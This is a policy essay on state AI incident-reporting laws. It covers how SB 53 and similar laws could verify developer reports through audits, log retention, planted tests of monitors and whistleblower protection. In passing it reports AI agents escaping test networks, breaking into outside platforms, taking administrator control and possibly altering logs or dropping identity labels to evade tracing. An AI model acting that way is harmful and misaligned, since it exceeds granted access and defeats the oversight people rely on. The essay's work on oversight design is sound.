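The public gets far less data under the AI laws than it does from NHTSA. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt incident reports from public records requests and require only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. SB 53's exemption also covers reports from employees. According to CalMatters, California's summary won't identify which models pose a threat.

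SB 53's wording, which Counsel Stack reproduces, creates further problems for analysts. The summary covers incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed since its last one, so a backlog could push incidents into the next year's summary. The office must review developers' reports but may ignore those from the public. It must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It doesn't have to disclose these omissions, so readers could not tell whether a short summary reflected few incidents or many omissions. The office could fix most of this without new legislation by publishing how many reports it received, reviewed and left out, grouped by incident date.

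### Why removing names fails with few companies

Anonymity works when many people could have filed a report, as in aviation. But only about five to eight large AI developers will report to California, and New York must publish a list of the large developers that register there. If an anonymous summary mentioned an agent that escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into a platform for sharing AI models, people in the field would recognise OpenAI.

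Removing more detail only partly solves this. Lambert matches Tesla's censored reports to local news stories about fatal crashes using the city, vehicle, speed and time of day. Companies can also work out by subtraction whose incidents make up much of a published total. For example, if California reports nine incidents and two developers have already published accounts of four and three of them, a third developer that had none knows that the remaining two incidents belong to its other rivals, unless the first two developers had more that they did not publish.

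An office could withhold any figure based on reports from only one or two companies, as statistical agencies often do. But if it sorted 12 incidents by SB 53's four kinds and by internal or external use, the average cell would contain 1.5 incidents, and nearly every cell would be withheld. False names such as "Developer B" would let readers follow one company over time, but anyone who identified the company behind a single incident would learn its whole history. Anonymity is also unfair to careful developers, because readers may suspect all of them after one company's failure.

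### Four ways to release more

**Named release** would follow NHTSA's model. The agency told companies in advance that it would publish everything except the three fields they may claim as confidential. An AI law could do the same, but publish a claimed field automatically unless the office upheld the claim within, say, 60 days. This would avoid the problem with Tesla's narratives. Companies have more to lose by reporting when they are named, which would discourage reports of near misses most, so named release suits grave incidents best.

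**Delayed release** protects information that is only temporarily sensitive. A description of how an AI agent escaped could help others exploit the same weakness until the developer fixes it. A statute could set a publication date, such as a year after the report, and let the office postpone it for a stated reason. Without a fixed date, officials would have little reason to release anything embarrassing.

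**Tiered access** gives vetted researchers records that the public can't see. Texas does this with police accounts of car crashes. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) analysed about five million of these accounts under an agreement with the state's transportation department, which had first removed names and telephone numbers. Some identifying details remained, so *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used the same system, could not publish the accounts. It released its code and a table of results for all 254 Texas counties instead. Others can check the method but need their own agreement to repeat the analysis.

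Jang and *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* both used commercial AI models to read crash reports. A researcher who did this with confidential AI incident reports might send details of one developer's failures to a competitor, or to the company under study. An AI office's agreement with researchers should therefore require them to use models running on computers that no reporting company controls, a rule that matters less for car crashes.

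Published lessons describe a failure and its remedy without naming the company. An office could warn that agents had submitted real forms after practice websites failed to load, and recommend blocking live sites during tests. The pilot Gabriel Accascina argues in CircleID that any exceptions to publishing such lessons should be documented and time-limited. The company could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but would not decide alone whether publication was safe. Readers may still guess which company was involved, but a lesson needs far less detail than an incident report.

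| Material | Public release | Vetted researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Grave incidents | Company, model, dates and coded facts after a fixed delay | Full reports |
| Contained control incidents | Lessons at once; yearly totals | Coded records with company names |
| Near misses | Lessons and combined totals | Counts by company and category |
| Exposure | An index or rounded figures | Exact figures |

California would probably have to amend SB 53 to give researchers access to individual reports. The law lets the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it does not list universities or other outside researchers.

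## Checking that reports are true and complete

Even researchers who could read every report in an office's files would see only what companies chose to send. To find out what a company left out or got wrong, somebody has to compare its reports with evidence the company did not select.

Such checks matter more when fines are small, because checking raises the chance that someone exposes a concealed incident. Suppose exposure would lead to a $1 million fine and $10 million in other losses for a company. Raising the chance of exposure from 20% to 30% would add nearly three times as much to the expected cost of concealment as tripling the fine. A legislature that can't agree on larger fines can still give companies more reason to report by requiring better checks.

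The people who check reports also need a reason to tell the truth. The best evidence on how to give them one comes from a field experiment on pollution audits in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Plants chose and paid their own auditors, although the regulator could strike off dishonest ones and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees ($480), but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

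Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took all 473 plants subject to these private audits in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half for a new system, which ran for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
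- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end, the colleges repeated readings at a sample of those plants too. The table shows the share of airborne particle readings that were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

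| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that hired them, so the drop in false reports can't be due to better auditors joining the new system.

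Average pollution from plants under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, probably because the regulator punished extreme violations far more often than small ones. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time for readings up to one and a half times the limit. The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

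The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses had an effect of their own. Two years may also be too short to reveal whether auditors and re-checkers would start to collude.

The new system did much less for completeness. About 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, and the new system did not measurably change that share. An AI law likewise needs separate checks for false reports and missing ones.

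### What carries over to AI auditors

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues believe that the same conflict of interest exists in every market for outside audits. A state could avoid this conflict by choosing the auditors itself and paying them from a fund that developers pay into. New York already charges large developers for a share of its AI office's costs, so such a fund would not be very new.

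An AI audit is harder to repeat than a pollution reading, because an opinion that a developer has "substantially complied" with the law is not a measurement that a second team can take again. The law could require auditors to report some findings that a second team can reproduce, such as the number of incidents in a given sample of logs or the score on a given test. The office could then have a second team redo a random share of these findings and pay auditors partly by accuracy.

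Gujarat's yearly auditor assignments may be too short for AI. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's affairs, as they surely would with an AI developer's computer systems.

Gujarat's fall in pollution may have no equivalent in AI. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, whereas California's attorney general can seek $1 million per violation. More honest AI audits might therefore give policymakers better evidence without changing what developers do.

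### GovAI's seven recommendations

The voluntary investigations that followed the Hugging Face breach produced useful lessons but left important questions unanswered, according to GovAI's September 2026 brief. European rules did not make up for this, since they don't require an outside investigation or require developers to share lessons across the industry. The brief makes seven recommendations, which are set out here beside California's current law.

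| GovAI's recommendation | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Not required |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Partly covered, but most kinds of incident require injury or disaster |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | Not required |
| Require more reliable attribution of actions to agents | Not required |
| Specify the data developers must preserve | Developers must keep text they redact from published documents for five years |
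| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | None |
| Require plans to fix failures, check the repairs and share the lessons | Frameworks must describe how developers respond to incidents, but the state need not check repairs |

SB 53 is weakest on the recommendations that would let somebody verify a report.

### Keeping the logs

An investigator can't examine records that nobody kept. Slides by Amazon Web Services (2026), hosted by NIST, list evidence that its customers often lack, including logs of prompts and answers, model version histories, and traces of agents' decisions. The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA includes collecting, retaining and analysing evidence among its ten key practices, but all ten are voluntary. A statute would have to specify which records companies must keep and for how long.

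Recent cases suggest a minimum period for keeping logs. Anthropic took 72 days to discover its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, and about four months or more to discover the visa application from May 2026. It found a January break-in only after the summer's disclosures, when it reviewed its cybersecurity tests. If the company had deleted its logs after 90 days, it would have kept the record of the tip but lost the records of the other two incidents before discovering them.

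| Record | Possible minimum | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' instructions, actions, tool use and network requests, with times | One year | Some incidents come to light after six months |
| Model versions, permissions and active safeguards | Three years | Analysts can compare failures across models |
| Monitoring alerts, and staff's reasons for dismissing them | Three years | Inspectors can see what the company noticed but did not report |
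| Everything related to a known or suspected incident | Five years, or longer if the office asks | Routine deletion can't destroy the evidence |

Nobody has tested these periods for AI, so the office should be able to change them. Storage would cost little. Anthropic's widest search covered 481 million transcripts, and if each were one megabyte, keeping them all would cost roughly $10,000 a month at a cloud price of $20 per terabyte.

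Privacy is a stronger reason to limit the one-year rule, because thieves would want a year of customers' conversations. The rule could cover tests, internal use and agents that act on outside systems, but not ordinary chats.

Logs also need protection from the agents they describe. During the July events, agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's systems, and an agent with that much control might be able to alter records. Developers should store logs where the agents can't reach them. They could also send the office a daily hash, a short code calculated from the whole log file. The office couldn't work out the log's contents from the hash. Changing even one character of the log would change the hash, so an inspector could detect later tampering, but not events that the developer never logged.

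### Tracing an action to an agent

Investigators also need to work out which agent did what, and whose agent it was. When hundreds of agents share accounts, a log may show that "the test account" downloaded a file, but not which agent did so or what instructions that agent had.

A developer can give every agent its own identifier and login, and record each agent's model version, task and responsible employee. Two of the technical controls that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend would also help. Developers would discard computing infrastructure after one use, so that one agent's traces don't mix with another's, and route any network access through a monitored gateway that records every outgoing request.

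Outsiders need a simpler marker, such as a signed label on an agent's web requests that names the developer. A police force that received a strange tip could then see at once that it came from an AI model and whom to call. But an agent that has broken out of its limits may drop the label or use a stolen login. The label would therefore identify careless agents more reliably than evasive ones, and investigators would need the gateway's records to identify the rest.

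### Inspections and planted tests

Random inspection works best against developers that hide incidents often. Suppose inspectors examine a random 10% of a developer's test runs and recognise any incident they see. If the developer has hidden 20 incidents in 20 different runs, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If it has hidden only one, the chance is 10%. The office should choose the runs itself, after the developer has filed its report for the period. Otherwise the developer could alter the records of the runs it expected inspectors to examine.

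Inspectors also need to know whether a company would have noticed an incident. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) reports that evaluators such as METR told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If the monitoring model misses an event, the company may honestly report nothing.

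Planted tests can measure how often a company detects breaches. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which an authority secretly changes something and observes whether the person responsible reports it. An inspector could stage 50 harmless breaches in a closed network, such as by having a scripted agent try to reach a blocked address. If the company's monitors caught 35, the estimated detection probability would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. Analysts need this probability more than any other figure to interpret a count of incidents, and they can't get it from ordinary reports. The estimate applies only to the kinds of breach the inspectors staged, and monitors may do worse on unfamiliar ones.

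### Investigating grave incidents

After a serious incident, the developer usually has the best evidence and the most to lose from a full account. GovAI therefore wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. A statute could require an investigation whenever someone dies, an agent enters an outsider's private system, or an agent takes administrator-level control of any system. The office should appoint and pay the investigators, for the same reason it should appoint auditors.

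Air safety offers a model for separating investigation from punishment. The National Transportation Safety Board finds causes and recommends changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules and imposes penalties.

California's dealings with OpenAI show what can happen when investigation and enforcement are combined. The state opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and subpoenaed the company on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders, and the complaint accuses the company of refusing to give details about "the full universe of incidents" it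 knew of. No court has tested these allegations yet. Still, a company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to hand over as little as it can, and an investigator without the power to seek fines might learn more.

### Victims, outsiders and employees

Outside reports directly test whether developers' reports are complete. If a victim reports an incident and the developer has filed nothing by the deadline, the office knows to question that developer. NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to set up channels for reports from affected third parties. The state needs its own channel too, because a developer could ignore a complaint that nobody else received.

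News coverage can also help an office check companies' reports. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued five AI companies, and their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents drawn from press reports, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a model that got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. These are the plaintiffs' allegations, but an office could check each one against its files in an afternoon.

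Employees are often the only people who can reveal an incident that had no outside victim. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, but it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

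The definition seems to leave out contractors and many of the engineers who build and run tests. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected legal violations, but an AI agent's brief escape from a test network may not be a violation.

Narrow whistleblower protection can greatly reduce the chance that someone reports a concealed incident. If 30 people know about the incident and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 45%. If only five feel safe enough to consider reporting it, the chance falls to about 10%. Drafters could protect all staff, contractors and outside evaluators who report, in good faith, any event that the law requires companies to record.

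### The Midas Project's complaint

Outsiders can check whether a company has met some of its duties without inside help. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties, OpenAI said it would assess each new model and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

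In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. Because a large developer must follow its own framework, each failure could carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

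OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular legal requirements. The Midas Project replied that the older policy has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the July breach had just illustrated. OpenAI's response may explain the missing cyber tier, since it had published a cyber rating under the older policy, but it doesn't explain the missing assessment of loss of control.

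OpenAI and The Midas Project had already disagreed in February over safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected the watchdog's reading of the Preparedness Framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a pattern in which companies set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model.

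The attorney general's investigation, subpoena and lawsuit have focused on incidents caused by OpenAI's models, and the suit relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law. A successful suit would not settle whether SB 53 required the missing tiers.

The watchdog could make its case because both the promise and the model documents were public. The same framework has sections on detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI follows them. Public scrutiny therefore favours companies that break their promises in private. It may also lead companies to promise less, since each company writes the standard that the state enforces. A law could counter this by setting minimum promises and requiring companies to provide a table with each new model, listing every commitment and linking to the evidence that they kept it.

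### Cost, secrecy and scarce auditors

Developers can fairly object that audits are expensive. A $2 million audit would be twice California's maximum fine for one violation and 0.4% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. But companies already keep logs and run monitors for their own purposes, so much of the material auditors need already exists. The office can also limit the expense by inspecting samples and saving full investigations for serious incidents.

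Confidentiality is a more serious concern because logs can expose trade secrets, personal data and security weaknesses, and a state office that collected them from every developer would attract hackers. Inspectors can avoid this by working on the developer's premises and taking away only counts, hashes and short extracts. The law should also bar auditors from working for a developer's rivals for some years after an audit.

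Qualified auditors are scarce, and many of the people who understand the most advanced models have worked for the companies that build them. But much of the work doesn't require that expertise. Ordinary security and accounting firms can check whether logs have gaps, whether dates agree and whether the company reported every incident in its own records. Specialists could then concentrate on questions such as whether a dangerous-capability test was adequate. There are only five to eight large developers to audit, so a team of four for each would require at most 32 people.

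### The office's powers and staff

SB 53 tells California's Office of Emergency Services to collect and review reports, but gives it no express power to inspect a developer's logs. An office that had to verify reports would need the power to:

- order a company to preserve records as soon as an incident comes to light
- choose and examine samples of logs, and stage planted tests
- appoint auditors and investigators and recover their cost from developers
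- interview employees and contractors without their managers present
- demand corrections, and refer false or missing reports to the attorney general

The table gives a rough estimate of the staff needed for eight large developers. It assumes quarterly inspections that each take two people three weeks, and two grave incidents a year that each take four people four months.

| Work | Full-time staff |
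|---|---|
| Reading and matching reports, including those from the public | 3 |
| Inspections and planted tests | 4 |
| Investigations of grave incidents | 3 |
| Legal work and whistleblower cases | 2 |
| Secure data systems | 2 |
| **Total** | **14** |

At $300,000 a person, including overheads, the office would cost $4.2 million a year, or about $525,000 for each developer. That is roughly 0.1% of the smallest developer's revenue.

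Hiring inspectors would be harder than funding them, because AI companies can pay technical specialists far more than states can. California, New York and Illinois could share one inspection team, since their laws cover the same developers and use nearly the same definitions. Developers would then face one set of inspections instead of three, and the states would not compete for the same few experts.

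## Judging a law in its first years

Inspections can show whether one developer's reports are true. To judge the law as a whole, an evaluator also needs to know whether the reports arrive promptly, cover the events that matter and lead to any action.

### Seven measures

| Measure | Bad value | What a bad value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of independently known reportable incidents that developers reported | Low | Concealment, or disagreement over the trigger |
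| Time from occurrence to detection | Long | Weak monitoring |
| Time from detection to report | Long, or bunched just before the deadline | Slow legal review, or too generous a deadline |
| Share of required fields completed | Low | Questions that developers can't answer, or an office that doesn't chase answers |
| Agreement between two coders (kappa) | Low | Vague categories or vague narratives |
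| Share of reports that lead to a follow-up question, a warning or a rule change | Low | Reports that nobody reads, or that contain too little to act on |
| Cost per report | High | Too few reports, or too long a form |

To calculate the first measure, the evaluator lists reportable incidents that became known through victims, journalists or employees, and checks how many of them the developers had reported before they became public. If developers had reported 9 out of 20, the share would be 45%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 66%. The share for all incidents is probably lower, because developers have less reason to report an event that no outsider is likely to discover.

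The same list can measure coverage, which is the share of known serious incidents that the law required anyone to report. Coverage could be close to zero even if developers reported every incident the law required them to.

Delays look too short in a law's first year because the figures leave out incidents that haven't been detected yet. Anthropic's false police tip took 72 days to detect, and a November incident with the same delay would be missing from that year's figures. The evaluator should therefore wait another year before calculating the typical delay for any year's incidents.

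Good scores on some measures are also misleading. Companies will nearly always complete a four-item form, even if it reveals little. A follow-up question after every report suggests that the form lacks a field. Kappa is unstable when there are few reports. If two coders each split 12 reports evenly between two categories and agree on 10, kappa is 0.67, but one more disagreement lowers it to 0.50.

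Cost per report depends mostly on the number of reports. An office that costs $4.2 million a year would spend $350,000 per report if it received 12 reports, or $10,500 if it received 400. It could lower this figure by collecting thousands of trivial reports, so the evaluator should also calculate the cost per warning issued or policy question answered.

### How to read silence

A year without reports can mean that nothing reportable happened or that companies kept quiet. The Poisson distribution helps to show how much an evaluator can infer. It gives the chance of each possible count when events occur independently at a steady average rate. If λ is the average number of reportable events a year, and p is the chance that a company both notices and reports each one, then

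chance of no reports = exp(−λ × p)

If 10 events are expected each year and each has a 10% chance of being reported, the office would receive one report a year on average, and the chance of receiving none in a year is exp(−1), or about 37%. If each event has a 50% chance of being reported, the chance of receiving none falls to exp(−5), or about 0.7%.

| Expected events a year | No reports if p is 10% | No reports if p is 50% | No reports if p is 90% |
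|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 61% | 41% |
| 3 | 74% | 22% | 7% |
| 10 | 37% | 0.7% | 0.01% |

If an evaluator knew that about ten reportable events had occurred, they could learn a lot from receiving no reports, because that would be about 55 times as likely if companies report 10% of events as if they report 50%. Without that knowledge, they can learn little, because receiving no reports is about as likely when ten events occur and companies report 10% of them (37%) as when one event occurs and companies report 90% (41%).

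The formula also assumes that companies decide separately about each event. Suppose one developer has all ten events, and its lawyers are equally likely to advise reporting all of them or none. On average, the office receives half the events, but the chance that it receives none is about 50% instead of 0.7%. With so few developers, a single legal opinion could lead to a year without reports.

A drafter can make an absence of incident reports more informative by requiring a nil return, a signed quarterly statement that a developer had no reportable incidents. The statement should also give the number of agent sessions the developer monitored and the number of alerts its staff investigated. An inspector could then check a specific claim, and a developer that concealed an incident would have to sign a false statement. California could add the nil return to the summaries of internal-use risk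 that large developers already send.

### How to read a rising count

More reports can mean more danger, more use or better reporting, and each explanation predicts a different change in other data.

| Explanation | Data needed | What the evaluator would see |
|---|---|---|
| More danger | All the data below | A rise that remains after the other adjustments |
| More use | Agent-hours or sessions | Reports rise in proportion to use |
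| Better detection | Planted tests | Monitors catch a larger share of staged breaches |
| Better reporting | Independently known incidents | Developers report a larger share of them |
| A wider trigger | Reports coded under the old and new definitions | The count rises only under the new definition |

Suppose reports triple from 20 to 60 while use rises by 50%, the share of incidents that developers detect rises from 50% to 75%, and the share of detected incidents they report rises from 60% to 80%. The last three changes multiply the expected count by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.33, or 3, which explains the whole increase. But if the reporting share had risen only to 65%, the same count would imply that the true incident rate had risen by about 23%. An office that can't estimate these shares reasonably well should publish the count without calling it a trend in safety.

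### SB 53's first year

California has not published an official count of the incident reports it received in 2026, so outsiders can't tell how many there were, if any. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) describes its reporting portal in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* but gives no figures there. As of August, Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* listed nothing about SB 53, but the first annual report isn't due until 2027.

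| Measure | Public record for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Known reportable incidents that developers reported | No figure; officials said the Hugging Face breach was not reportable |
| Occurrence to detection | No official figure; Anthropic's voluntary disclosures show delays of 72 days and about four months |
| Detection to report | No figure for reports to the state; Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police |
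| Fields completed | No figure; the statute requires only four items |
| Coder agreement | No figure; the reports are confidential |
| Follow-ups, warnings and rule changes | No figure; the governor's order followed incidents that had become public |
| Cost per report | No figure |

The record on coverage is poor. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, but the best-known of them fell outside the state's reporting duty. Cal OES could list all these incidents, check each against the law's reporting trigger and publish the share the law covered.

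The law's published documents have been more useful, since they gave the Midas Project the basis for its complaint against OpenAI.

Compliance is easier to check for internal-use summaries than for incident reports, because the office knows each developer's schedule and can work out how many summaries it should have received. The first annual report could give that total next to the number that arrived, without naming anyone.

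### California's review of its own law

SB 53 includes a yearly review by the Department of Technology. The Governor of California (2025) described the review as drawing on stakeholders' views, technological developments and international standards. That description doesn't mention incident reports, so the state could recommend updates every year without using the evidence the law collects.

Events overtook that process. On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which gave the Government Operations Agency and Cal OES until 16 November to recommend changes. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that the order asked how to:

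- extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents"
- require independent verification of safety frameworks
- place outside evaluators in AI companies
- require a "kill switch" for emergencies

The order did not itself impose a shutdown requirement, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

California released the recommendations on 18 November. They would expand incident reporting and require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. They would also have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, and let it order a dangerous model's immediate shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. If the legislature adopted all the recommendations, California would no longer have a low-penalty disclosure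 law.

The governor's summary of the proposals gives a direction for incident reporting but no new definition, deadline or list of fields. Those details will determine whether the wider duty produces usable evidence. For example, "loss of control" could mean only an attack on an outsider or also include every blocked attempt to reach the internet, and the broader reading could add thousands of reports a year.

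The order also told agencies to speed up work on two audit laws that Newsom had recently signed. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). But SB 813 gives developers some reason to volunteer, because a court may treat an audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a company's liability. The state must set criteria for the verification organisations by 1 May 2027, and the registry starts in 2029.

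Voluntary audits will probably attract the developers that expect to do well, so their average result won't represent the industry. The two laws could still help by creating a supply of qualified auditors for a later mandate. Illinois will require audits from 2028, a year before California's registry opens, and could give California an early comparison.

Meanwhile, a California Assembly committee held a hearing on SB 53's outcomes on 27 October, more than two months before the first annual report was due (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, promised a comprehensive package of bills in the next session. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra pledged to act quickly after taking office in January (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges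 January Action*). A December bill, the Assure Act, would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

### Whether to tighten the law now

There is a case for tightening SB 53 even without the missing count. Its reporting trigger didn't cover the Hugging Face breach, and another year of reports under the same trigger would leave out similar events. Even OpenAI wants the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The Carnegie Endowment's guide to SB 53 predicts that incidents will become more frequent and consequential as AI improves.

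Delays are also longer than they seem. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January, unless two-thirds of legislators approve an urgency clause. A wider trigger passed in 2027 would therefore normally apply from January 2028, and the first full year of data would not be complete until 2029. Waiting for the second annual report before acting would add another year.

Patience is most justified in judging whether the law reduces harm. Companies are still learning what to report, and the laws in New York and Illinois do not take effect until January 2027. A disclosure law's effect on harm can take years to detect, as the research on breach notification and identity theft showed. Frequent changes to definitions would also make it harder to compare one year with the next.

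Few other countries could provide an answer sooner. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Waiting a few years won't reveal trends if reports are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the report rate with a standard 5% test, an analyst needs about 23 expected reports in the period before the change, and an equally long period afterwards. Each period would last nearly eight years at three reports a year, but less than three months at 100 a year. A narrow reporting trigger therefore weakens the argument for waiting, because it delays the evidence that would justify a decision.

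The Carnegie guide supports parts of both cases. It treats SB 53 as a critical first step, and recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and strengthen independent assessment. It also warns that early choices, such as how to triage incident reports, will shape the state's approach for years. Some of its writers and advisers have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or Cal OES, so they now have a stake in how the law develops.

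California has enough evidence to fix faults visible in the statute, including the trigger, the single date field and the optional amended reports. It doesn't yet have enough to tell whether disclosure has made AI safer, or whether disclosure with a better trigger would make shutdown powers and mandatory standards unnecessary. Legislators may still want those powers to protect against a catastrophe, but they should not present the first year of SB 53 as proof that disclosure can't work.

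### Review dates and tests of failure

A statute can set separate review dates for questions that take different amounts of time to answer.

| Review | Question | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | Do the trigger and form work? | Known incidents, missing fields, coder agreement |
| After three years | Are reports complete, prompt and useful? | Inspections, planted tests, delays, warnings issued |
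| After six years | Are incidents becoming less frequent or less harmful? | Adjusted incident rates and independent records of harm |

For SB 53, those dates fall in early 2027, 2029 and 2032. An incident that exposes a serious gap should bring the next review forward.

The statute should also state in advance what would count as failure. Otherwise, supporters can cite a low number of reports as evidence of safety and a high number as evidence of good reporting, while opponents draw the opposite conclusions. The thresholds below are starting points, since nobody has tested them on AI reporting.

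| Evidence of failure | Consequence |
|---|---|
| An AI agent enters an outsider's private system and the law requires no report | The office proposes a new trigger within 90 days |
| Developers reported fewer than half of the known reportable incidents, with at least ten to count | Audits by state-appointed auditors begin |
| Monitors miss more than half of the staged breaches | The office sets minimum monitoring standards |
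| More than 20% of required answers are missing or still unknown in final reports | The office revises the form or refers developers for enforcement |
| The office issues no warning, lesson or proposed rule change in two years | The legislature must vote to renew or replace the reporting duty |

SB 53 would have failed the first test within seven months. The second test requires at least ten incidents to limit the effect of chance. If developers independently report 70% of incidents, they have about a 5% chance of reporting fewer than five of ten. If they report 30%, the chance is about 85%. A test based on three incidents would be wrong much more often.

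Fixed thresholds also create an incentive to game them. Developers might fill in fields with meaningless answers, and an office worried about failing the last test might issue a trivial warning to pass it. The evaluator should therefore read a sample of reports and warnings as well as count them.

The office that runs the system should not be the only one to evaluate it. In California, the State Auditor could also evaluate it and publish the results without naming companies. SB 53 already allows Cal OES to send incident reports to "appropriate state agencies", so the auditor could probably examine them without an amendment.
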